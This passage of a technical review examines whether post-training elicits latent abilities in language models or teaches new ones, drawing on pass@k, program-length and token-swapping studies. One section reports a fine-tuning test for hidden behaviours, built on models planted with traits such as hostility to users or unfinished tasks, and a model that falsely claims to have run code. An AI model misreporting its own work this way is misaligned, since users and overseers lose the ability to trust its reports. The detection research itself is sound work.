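Other experiments limit the number of trained parameters but not the training data. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Morris and colleagues built their 13 numbers around the network's most important directions, so it is striking that randomly chosen parameters work at all.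 However, "up to half" describes the best cases, and the number of parameters doesn't measure how much data the training used.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Donoway also worked on, turns the idea into a test. The researchers fine-tune a model on examples of a behaviour while updating only a random share of the available parameters, then divide the resulting score by the score from updating all of them. One of the models they tested was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. An earlier search through many prompts had found some that made it claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers updated 5% of the adapter's parameters, the false claims about code reached 64% of the score from updating all of them, while the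 other two behaviours stayed at 0%.

When Kane and colleagues trained all the parameters, the difference disappeared, because the model readily learned all three behaviours. It learned none of them when they trained too few parameters. The success of an ordinary fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence of what was already in the model.

The team also built five models, each with a different hidden behaviour, so they knew the right answer in advance. In four of the five, training 5% of the parameters brought out the model's own hidden behaviour almost as fully as training all of them, but did not do the same for the other behaviours. The exception was a model that left tasks unfinished. However, these tendencies take little skill, since any of the models could have written an angry reply, so it is unclear whether the test would work as well for a difficult ability.

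### From "short" to "already there"

These experiments support the claim that it takes little fine-tuning to bring out an ability a model already has. The argument for elicitation depends on the converse, that an ability which appears after little fine-tuning was already there, but this does not follow.

One reason is that program length doesn't measure the work of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, although they trained their adapters on full datasets. For the instruction-following test, they took the training answers from Olmo 3 32B Thinking, which had itself been post-trained. However long the search, a program can't hold more information than its length allows, so 4,358 bits could not contain a mathematics textbook. But a few bits can matter a great deal if they are hard to find, as the 13 numbers of Morris and colleagues were.

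Program length also leaves out how long the program takes to run, which makes chess a counterexample. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. It played tens of millions of games against itself, trained on the results, and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. The instructions for this are short: the rules, a way of searching through moves, and a training loop. Not counting software libraries, they might fill a few tens of kilobytes. Superhuman chess therefore has a low C(T_δ), even though no part of the system could play at the start.

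If the same program has access to a language model that has never seen a chess game, the program can ignore the model. C(T_δ | θ) is then low too, even though the language model could not already play chess.

The formal definition avoids this mistake because it applies only to tasks with a high C(T_δ), and chess isn't one. For chess, the difference I(T_δ; θ) would correctly be close to zero. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this difference, because finding the shortest program that works without a model is so hard. Instead, they chose tasks that plausibly have a high C(T_δ). This assumption is reasonable for word problems, because no short set of rules generates the English language.

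Even a high C(T_δ) doesn't settle the matter, because a model may learn one part of a task in pretraining and another through later practice. For example, a pretrained model might read English but be unable to reason in several steps. A short program could have it invent problems with checkable answers, attempt them, and train on its successes. C(T_δ) would be high because the task requires knowing English, and C(T_δ | θ) would be low because the program is short. But if the practice worked, the model would have learned to reason in several steps after pretraining, while the program ran.

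EDL counts only the information in the answers, so it doesn't measure computation either. It is also hard to interpret for simple rules. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single well-chosen answer can identify which of many possible rules applies, and they use this to explain how one example can bring out an ability. But a model that reads well could also pick up a newly invented rule, such as "answer B whenever the question mentions a river", from a few examples. The low EDL would show that the rule was easy for this model to learn, but it would be a stretch to say that the model already knew it.

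With unlimited computation, the distinction between adding an ability and selecting one nearly disappears. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) gives a proof that a base model, with no change to its weights, can approximate its fine-tuned version to within a stated margin of error. The proof assumes unbounded computing resources and a prompt that contains the fine-tuning dataset, so the model could be learning the skill from the prompt. The paper extends the result to limited prompts and partial datasets, but the model could still be learning from the examples it is given.

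### Limiting the computation

One remedy is to restrict what the added part can compute. Chen, Perin and colleagues set a very strict limit in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They call knowledge superficial only if a pretrained model can show it after only its output layer is trained. This layer is the final matrix, which turns the network's last activations into a score for each token, so it can only reweigh what the earlier layers have already computed. Training this layer alone was not enough for good performance on GSM8K and other reasoning tasks, and they conclude that fine-tuning for reasoning does more than bring out superficial knowledge.

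Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the output layer is a poor place to look for short programs. When they tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, the programs were neither short nor accurate. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a single matrix can read it off. They are right that failure at the output layer doesn't show that the model lacks an ability, because a small change deeper in the network may bring it out. But success at the output layer would be unusually good evidence that the model already had the ability, since that layer can do so little by itself.

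A limit on computation would keep that advantage without singling out one layer. Let C_*t*(T_δ | θ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches δ in at most *t* operations per question, including a share of any training it does before it answers. If *t* is only slightly more than the number of operations in an ordinary answer, prompts and ready-made adapters stay within the limit, but a long self-play run does not. A short program that succeeds under such a limit must get most of its computation from θ. Running the same program on an untrained network would help confirm this.

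It matters that *t* is a firm limit. An older measure, from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A run of 10²¹ operations adds only about 70 bits, so a short self-play program would still have a low total.

The search for the program needs its own measure, such as the number of examples or graded attempts it used. Otherwise the 13 trained numbers look like stronger evidence than URIAL's page of text simply because they are shorter, even though finding them took a long training run, whereas a person wrote the page.

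By this standard, the 4,358-bit program for Olmo 3 32B is among the best evidence for elicitation. It can hold only a prompt or a handful of examples, needs little extra computation, and brings the model to 72.2% on GSM8K. SmolLM3's rise from 58.4% to 82.8% is harder to explain as elicitation, because it followed trillions of tokens of further training and no short program for the pretrained model came close to the higher score. Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for either measure, because a short training script can produce a long run, and the model writes its own training examples during the run.

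## Whether reinforcement learning reaches past the base model

Neither program length nor EDL clearly measures the effect of reinforcement learning, so researchers have mostly used a more direct test. They give the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problems and compare which ones each solves. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up given enough attempts. If training adds a skill, the trained model should still solve problems that the base model never does.

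### The base model catches up

In April 2025 Yue and colleagues ran this test on models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The training used GSM8K and a set of competition problems, and rewarded only correct final answers. The team compared the trained models with their base models on six benchmarks, from school word problems to AIME 2024. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger sets and 1,024 on the two smallest, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples.

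The trained models were ahead at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them as *k* increased, usually when it was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at *k* = 128. Two models known for high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began almost 30 points ahead of their base models and still lost the lead.

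The lists of solved problems show the same thing in more detail. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all among those 23. On a run of about 50 programming problems, a model that had already been through some fine-tuning solved 23 before reinforcement learning and 20 after, including one it hadn't solved before. The other models in the programming tests had also been fine-tuned already, so those comparisons isolate reinforcement learning but don't start from a true base model.

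Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled pass@1 and hardly changed pass@256. Most of the drop in pass@256 came later, when pass@1 was rising slowly. One of the five other algorithms tested, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the base model at pass@256 on all three problem sets. The evidence that reinforcement learning failed to widen the set of solvable problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it must narrow that set.

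Distillation did widen the set of problems the model could solve. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model stayed well ahead at every *k*. They conclude that a stronger teacher can supply ways of reasoning that the student lacked. However, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, so the distilled model had seen far more material than most models trained by reinforcement learning.

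Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, made a fairer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per problem, the supervised model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks. The reinforcement learning model solved fewer than the base model on four of them and more on the other two, AIME 2024 and 2025. On Minerva, with one attempt, the reinforcement learning model solved 40.8% of problems and the supervised model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the reinforcement learning model solved 55.2%, less than the base model's 63.2%, while the supervised model solved 66.9%.

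### Right answers by luck

Some of the base models' successes that came only after many attempts could be guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they removed AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right when told to answer without any reasoning. This left 18 of the 30 problems, and the pattern was similar. Second, they read solutions to the problems that each model rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME problems, the figures were five of six and four of six, leaving out one unclear case for the base model.

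Even careful readers can accept a flawed solution, though. The paper prints one base-model solution as correct despite two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many people in a town of 900 own all four of certain items. The solution gives one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the model still reaches the right answer, 73. It had found the right equation, so it wasn't guessing blindly, but the solution wasn't sound.

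Programming provides better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident. The base models overtook the trained ones there too, so guessing can't explain the whole pattern. But guessing does make comparisons at very large *k* less reliable when answers are short. Wu and colleagues report that a small base model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts, while its trained version solved 83.3%. Random guessing would solve nearly all of them in that many attempts. The trained model also gives fewer distinct answers, so it has fewer chances to be right by luck.

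### Problems lost and problems gained

Two models can have the same pass@k and solve different problems. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted thousands of questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and general knowledge by which version of a model solved them at least once. These are four of their eight comparisons:

| Trained model | Both versions | Only after training | Only before training | Neither |
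|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

In all eight comparisons, the models lost more questions than they gained from training. The first row matters most, because ProRL was supposed to be the counterexample. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) had argued that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning if it runs for long enough, and that negative results came from fields in which the base model was already well trained. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To keep it from settling on one way of answering, they penalised it for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy. Four of the eight ProRL authors also worked on *The Invisible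 Leash*, so they were partly re-examining their own result.

The new measurements support some of the original claim. On three kinds of puzzle, including one graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts tested. On other tasks it had only become more reliable. In a different graph-colouring task, training raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. In a leg-counting task, the trained model solved 28% of problems with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the base model solved 40%.

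The ratio of 175 losses to 48 gains makes the second ProRL model look worse than it was. Its starting model had solved 2,563 of the questions and missed 841, so there were about three times as many to lose as to gain. After training, the model missed 6.8% of the questions it had solved before and solved 5.7% of those it had missed. Some of the missed questions ask for obscure facts, which practice at reasoning is unlikely to teach.

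Chance also moves questions between the columns. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a run of 8,192 attempts will include a success only about 63% of the time. But if training had changed nothing, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses, so the excess of losses in every comparison is evidence of a real change. A likely cause is that training concentrates a model's attempts on the approaches that work most often, which makes problems that need a less common approach harder to solve.

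### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

The usual training method scores each answer against the average of its group, so a group in which every answer fails gives no signal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often this happens. A group of *G* answers is useful only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of that is

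*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*.

For groups of eight, *q* is 99% when *p* is 0.5 and about 8% when *p* is 0.01. When *p* is one in a million, only one group in 125,000 is useful. An ordinary training run would probably never produce one, so the model learns little from the problems it most needs to learn from.

Practice on easier problems, a hint, or a few solutions from a teacher can change this without solving the problem completely. If such help raises *p* from one in a million to 1%, useful groups become nearly 10,000 times as common, and reinforcement learning can then raise *p* further.

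Cai and colleagues had a model attempt each training problem up to 256 times to measure how hard it was for that model. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions from a teacher, some to problems it had solved only after dozens of attempts and some to problems it had not solved at all. Next they trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen so that some attempts would succeed. They repeated this cycle three times with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

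On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. The team counted 538 problems that the starting models had left unsolved, and the new method solved 226 of them. After training, 350 problems were unsolved, so these must include about 38 that the starting models had solved. Gains therefore outnumbered losses, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found.

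These figures warrant caution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published percentages imply that 53 problems were unsolved before training, but the count is 86. Some starting scores are also oddly low. A model that DeepSeek distilled from its own reasoning model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts. If a length limit cut its answers short, part of the gain could have come from learning to finish within the limit.

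The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from distilling the teacher's solutions and how much from reinforcement learning, because no model was trained on the solutions alone. The teacher was told to include a check halfway through each solution and to consider an alternative method. As with s1, a few dozen such examples could have led the model to check its work more often, which it could already do but rarely did. The result still supports the idea that a stepping stone lets training reach further.

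### Controlling what the base model has seen

Outsiders don't know exactly what a commercial base model was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether a solution is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by pretraining small models (100 million parameters) entirely on problems they had generated.

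Each problem starts as a graph. The points are quantities, the links show which quantities depend on which, and one point is the answer. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. A program turns the graph into words using a template, so the same calculation can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Because the team knew the graph, it could check every step of a solution. It counted a solution as correct only if the steps and the final answer were right, so lucky guesses didn't count.

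Zhang and colleagues pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. After pretraining, the models solved nearly all such problems within 128 attempts. They sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, using 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't, whichever range the model had practised on. This matches what Yue and colleagues found. But practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20, with gains of up to 42%. Practice problems that were too easy or much too hard did not have this effect. The proposed explanation for these differing results is that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only if pretraining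 covered the task thinly and the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do. Standard mathematics benchmarks don't meet the first condition, because base models have seen a lot of similar material.

Zhang and colleagues put several other results on synthetic tasks in the same category. In one, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to combine functions it already knew into new ones, and reported substantial gains.

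Such gains can arise when training makes each step of a calculation more reliable. For example, a model might get each step right 70% of the time before training and 90% of the time after, with each step independent of the others.

| Steps in problem | pass@1 before | pass@128 before | pass@1 after | pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 97% | 35% | 100% |
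| 20 | 0.08% | 10% | 12% | 100% |

On both short and long problems, training has made the model better at steps it could already do. On short problems it seems only to make the model more reliable, because pass@128 was already near its maximum, while on long ones it seems to create a new ability. The same training can therefore count as elicitation for a single step and as teaching for the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues' models may have learned more than this, since keeping track of twenty quantities could be a skill of its own, but their results can be explained without it.

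In a second experiment, the models saw problems with up to 20 operations in one template during pretraining, but only two-operation problems in another. When the second template made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning did not teach the models to do longer calculations in it. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. Pretraining may therefore need to supply only the basic vocabulary of a subject, not examples of its difficult solutions.

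In a talk at NeurIPS in late 2025, Yue and colleagues cited this work and listed training at the edge of a model's ability as one way past the limit they had found. The two sides are therefore closer than the titles of their papers suggest. They disagree mainly about how often current training meets the conditions needed to get past that limit.

### Sharpening and chaining

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar distinction in a blog post. They accept that reinforcement learning often just "sharpens" the base model, concentrating probability on answers the model already gives. They expect this when the model must keep its reasoning short (under about 8,000 tokens), when the training problems are all of one kind, and when the only reward is 0 or 1. Under those conditions, the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat whatever has worked, and each success makes the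 model more likely to sample the same solution and have it reinforced again.

They point to experiments that raised a model's mathematics scores by rewarding it for its formatting or its confidence, or by training it on a single problem. Careful prompting might have raised the scores as much. But they add that such methods have not shown promising results on harder competitions such as AIME, where solving a problem may require trying several strategies.

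They argue that a model can discover something new by chaining skills it already has. Base models are often better at checking a solution than at producing one. A model that writes an attempt, checks it and tries again is more likely to reach a correct answer than one that stops after its first attempt, so training rewards the longer text. Repeating this can produce chains of attempts and corrections that the base model would almost never have written, even though it could already do each step. Zhang and colleagues' longer calculations fit this description well.

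Setlur and Kumar also found that the kind of reward matters. They took hard problems that a model had failed in 256 attempts and trained it further. The model rarely solved any of them when it was rewarded only for the final answer, but it solved many when it was rewarded for progress at intermediate steps. Such rewards are another way to help a model reach harder problems, because attempts that all fail no longer all get the same score. ProRL suggests that longer training alone is not enough, since that model still lost more problems than it gained.

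### How many attempts should count

A base model could produce almost any answer eventually, so whether an answer is "within its reach" depends on the limit set on *k*, the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues defend their limit by pointing out that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. Wu and colleagues make the limit explicit by counting a question as accessible only if the chance of solving it in one attempt is above a chosen threshold.

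Even if a model has never solved a problem, its probability *p* of solving it on a single attempt may still be above a low threshold. If 256 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 1.2%. After 8,192 failures, the bound is about 0.04%.

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, *p*, from 10⁻⁶ to 0.5. Before training, the model's pass@256 on that problem is about 0.03%, and a person would need to sample roughly 693,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing at least one success.

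A good argument for calling this selection is that pretraining accounts for nearly all of the increase in the probability of success. A model that chose tokens blindly from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write any particular 1,000-token solution with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is about 16,600 bits when measured as −log₂ of the probability. For the base model, the figure for success is only 20 bits, and reinforcement learning removes 19 of them.

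On the other hand, those 19 bits raise the solution's frequency from about one sample in a million, too rare for anyone to see in practice, to about one in two. Training could not have found the solution by sampling from the base model, since only one group of eight in 125,000 would have contained it. The model must have improved on other problems first, until it became likely enough to solve this one for training to reinforce the solution, and saying that training "selected" the solution leaves out most of that process.

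This suggests setting *k* to roughly the number of attempts that the training run made at each problem. If the base model would have solved a problem within that many attempts, training could simply have found the solution and repeated it. If not, something else had to change first. In the longest run by Yue and colleagues, each step covered 128 problems with eight attempts at each. Over 450 steps and 2,000 problems, that comes to about 230 attempts per problem, so their limit of 256 was about right. For a run of that size, 8,192 would be far too high.

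The choice of limit doesn't help the case for the trained models in that experiment, which fell behind the base model at 256 attempts. It matters more for results like those of Zhang and colleagues, where the hardest problems were nearly unsolvable within 128 attempts but became solvable after the model practiced on easier ones. By this standard, training did more than select an existing ability, even if every step was familiar to the model.

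### What small open models say about large ones

Most of this evidence comes from models that anyone can download. The largest in the April 2025 experiments had 32 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues' 2026 models had 7 or 8 billion, and Zhang and colleagues' had 100 million. Testing a frontier model the same way would require its base version, and the leading American laboratories don't publish theirs.

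In their NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues also reported the same pattern in models with up to 72 billion parameters and in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a Mistral model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. They described its reasoning as near the frontier at the time. This is some evidence that the limit doesn't disappear with size, but one preliminary comparison from 2025 can't establish that it still holds for larger training runs.

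The effect of scale on this result is hard to predict. A larger base model already solves more problems, which leaves fewer for training to add. But it also occasionally solves harder problems, which gives training more successes to build on. Frontier developers can also train for longer and on more varied tasks, including ones in which the model uses tools and reacts to the results over many turns. Yue and colleagues list several of these factors as ones that might let reinforcement learning go further.

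Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero show that reinforcement learning can take a system far beyond its starting point. In the talk, Yue and colleagues give two reasons why language models may differ. There are far more possible texts than games of Go, and the habits a language model brings from pretraining make success possible but keep most of its attempts close to what it would have written anyway. Neither reason rules out progress through a series of intermediate problems, which is how Zhang and colleagues' small models improved. A developer could test whether training takes a frontier model beyond its base version by saving that version, recording how many attempts training made at each problem, and giving the base version the same number of attempts at problems held back from training.

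## What differs between a trained model and its base

Counting correct answers can show whether training let a model solve problems its base could not, but not what training changed. Researchers who have both versions can compare what the two would write at each point in an answer, substitute one model's choices for the other's, or compare their internal activations. These comparisons usually show that reinforcement learning changed rather little, but it is harder to say whether this means the model learned little.

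### Swapping tokens between models

At each position in an answer, both models read the same text so far and assign a probability to every possible next token. The simplest comparison is whether they rank the same token first, much as Lin and colleagues did before they built URIAL. A finer one uses both distributions in full. If the base model gives each token probability *p*, the trained model gives it *q*, and *m* is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

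D = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, D, between the two models' next-token distributions is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. Comparing the models by D can give a different result from comparing their most likely tokens. Suppose the only possible tokens are "So" and "Wait", and the base model gives them 60% and 40%. If the trained model reverses these figures, the top token changes but D is only 0.02. If it instead gives "So" 95%, the top token stays the same but D is about 0.10.

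*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it with reinforcement learning, SimpleRL and DAPO, which are named after their training recipes. On answers to AIME 2024 problems, the divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and 83% for DAPO, whose recipe allows larger updates.

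They then had one model write the answer, but used the other model's token wherever the divergence passed a set threshold. After a fixed number of swaps, the first model finished the answer alone. The table shows roughly how many swaps it took to raise the base model to the trained model's accuracy, or to lower the trained model to the base model's. It doesn't count swaps where both models chose the same token.

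| Model writing | Tokens taken from | Swaps per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On AIME 2025, 13 tokens from SimpleRL were enough to raise the base model's score from about 5% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own. Most of the base model's tokens that spoiled SimpleRL's answers looked reasonable in context.

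The trained models' top token was rarely one that the base model gave a low probability. At positions where the distributions clearly differed, SimpleRL's top token was among the base model's top three over 90% of the time, and DAPO's over 80%. About 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, while almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the base model, but they add that the rare exceptions may matter for reasoning. DAPO had more of these exceptions and also gained far more on AIME, though the two training runs differed in other ways.

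Supervised fine-tuning changed the same base model more. After training on 42,000 solutions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the model differed from its base at many more positions and more often promoted tokens from outside the base's top three. This fits the evidence that distillation can supply new solutions. But a model that imitates another model's prose will also differ from its base in wording, and the divergence measure doesn't distinguish changes in wording from changes in reasoning.

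In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) conclude more strongly that improving a model's reasoning this way involves selection rather than acquiring capabilities. In four pairs of models, the base and trained versions ranked different tokens first at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, and the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five. These disagreements occurred mostly where the base model was unsure. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens, was about 8 to 13 times as high there as elsewhere.

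Next, the researchers replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and the base model's accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model. This result was almost guaranteed, because both models always wrote their most probable token. Every token in the corrected answer was either one that both models would have written or one taken from the trained model. The corrected answer was therefore essentially the trained model's own, and this would be true however much that model had learned.

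In another, more informative version of the experiment, the program used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy was high, and left other disagreements uncorrected. This matched the trained model in one pair, came close in another, and brought substantial gains in the other two. The base model's uncertainty therefore indicates fairly well where its token needs replacing, but not which token should replace it.

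Akgül and colleagues also trained models to make these choices themselves. In their method, ReasonMaxxer, a base model writes 20 solutions to each of 50 problems that it sometimes gets right. Where the model is uncertain about the next token, training makes tokens from correct solutions more likely and those from wrong ones less likely, while holding its other predictions in place. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 70.6%, for about $5. Two models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning on thousands of problems scored 65.6% and 73.2%.

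ReasonMaxxer looks more like one small round of reinforcement learning than the alternative to it that the team describes, because it scores each solution against the average for its problem, as standard reinforcement learning does. ReasonMaxxer is still good evidence for elicitation, because 1,000 graded attempts are very little feedback for learning a new skill.

### Choosing the right token

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested what makes the borrowed tokens useful. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then built a hybrid that took the trained model's top token wherever the two models disagreed, about 4% of the time, and otherwise sampled from the base model. The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain. This design also makes a high score likely, because the trained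 model's favourite token is the hybrid's most probable token at every position. We learn more from giving the base model less help:

| Help given to the base model | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| The opening word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", plus its own top token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| The trained model's top token at each disagreement | 18.4% |

The trained model usually begins with "Alright". Supplying this one word to the base model, without any training, recovered 35% of the gain, so that part of the gain is elicitation. The figure is uncertain because the opening "Alright, I" reached only 11.6%, and the base model's own score varied by about two points between runs.

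The rest of the gain was harder to reproduce. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, so the team tried inserting the word into the base model's answers by rule. When one rule forced it after certain formulas, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Another rule forced it wherever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. Accuracy was 6.3%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Inserting "Wait" seems to help only a model that can already make use of it. Muennighoff and colleagues improved their s1 model this way, but they had first trained it on long solutions, and they added the word only when the model was about to stop.

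Pause words were a small part of what changed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined 38 correct answers by the hybrid to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. These answers contained about 240 replacements each. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were opening or pause words. Many of the replacements may have made no difference, and the counts don't show which ones mattered.

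The team also tested a literal version of the idea that reinforcement learning sharpens the base model. They sampled whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so an answer twice as probable as another should come up 16 times as often. On MATH-500, this recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain in three models. On AIME, it did not consistently improve results, though the sampling method was approximate and often failed to reach a final answer within the length limit. On hard problems, the correct answers that reinforcement learning favours can be quite different from the answers that this kind of sharpening favours, which are those already probable under the base model.

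With 256 attempts per problem, the base model caught up with the trained one, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. The base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. So the trained model's choices helped with some problems that it did not solve by itself. Training had made its answers less varied, so the number of problems it solves in many attempts may understate what it learned.

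### Comparing the networks

Other researchers look for the effects of training in the activations, with the tools Wang and colleagues used to find persona features. Sparse autoencoders break the activations into features, and steering vectors are directions researchers add to the activations while the model writes. If adding a steering vector reliably produces a behaviour, the rest of the network must already be able to turn that direction into the behaviour.

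In a 2024 ICLR paper, Jain and colleagues trained small transformers on synthetic tasks, such as counting how often a symbol appears, and then fine-tuned them to do something else. The models seemed to lose the old ability, but fine-tuning had mostly left the computation behind it intact and added what the team called a "wrapper" on top. Removing a few weights could bring the ability back. The experiments show that fine-tuning can hide an ability without destroying it. They don't rule out that it can also add one, and the tasks were much simpler than competition mathematics.

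In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They studied nine pairs of models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, four by distillation, and one, QwQ-32B, on worked reasoning and then by reinforcement learning.

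For each pair, a sparse autoencoder sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step. Typical steps in such reasoning are checking a result, backtracking and setting a subgoal. For each kind, the team trained a steering vector that pushed the base model towards the tokens the reasoning model predicted. They then combined the two models into a hybrid. If both models predicted the same next token, the hybrid used it. If not, the autoencoder identified the kind of step from the reasoning model's activations. The hybrid then added the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model generated the token.

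For models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids steered about 5% to 12% of tokens and closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. For distilled models, they closed only 11%. The hybrids for the two smallest distilled pairs closed essentially none of the gap, and those for the two largest closed about 15% to 20%. The QwQ hybrid closed about 20%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps its base can already perform, whereas distillation teaches it new steps.

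The base model carried out most of the steps in the first group, but the reasoning model processed the same text throughout and determined when to take each step. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the hybrid has too few vectors to succeed by memorising answers. That may be right, but the reasoning model can still pass on a lot of guidance. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the hybrid steers 100 of them, choosing from 15 kinds of step each time. Specifying which tokens to steer takes up to about 470 bits, and specifying the kinds of step takes up to about 390 more. By comparison, any whole number below a million fits in 20 bits. The vectors are too crude to spell out an answer, but these 860 bits could contain much of the skill needed to solve the problem.

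A distilled model copies its teacher's wording as well as its methods, and fifteen vectors may be too few to reproduce both. This could also explain the low figure for distillation, since the hybrids could then fail even where the base model knew the steps.

### Formatting and reasoning

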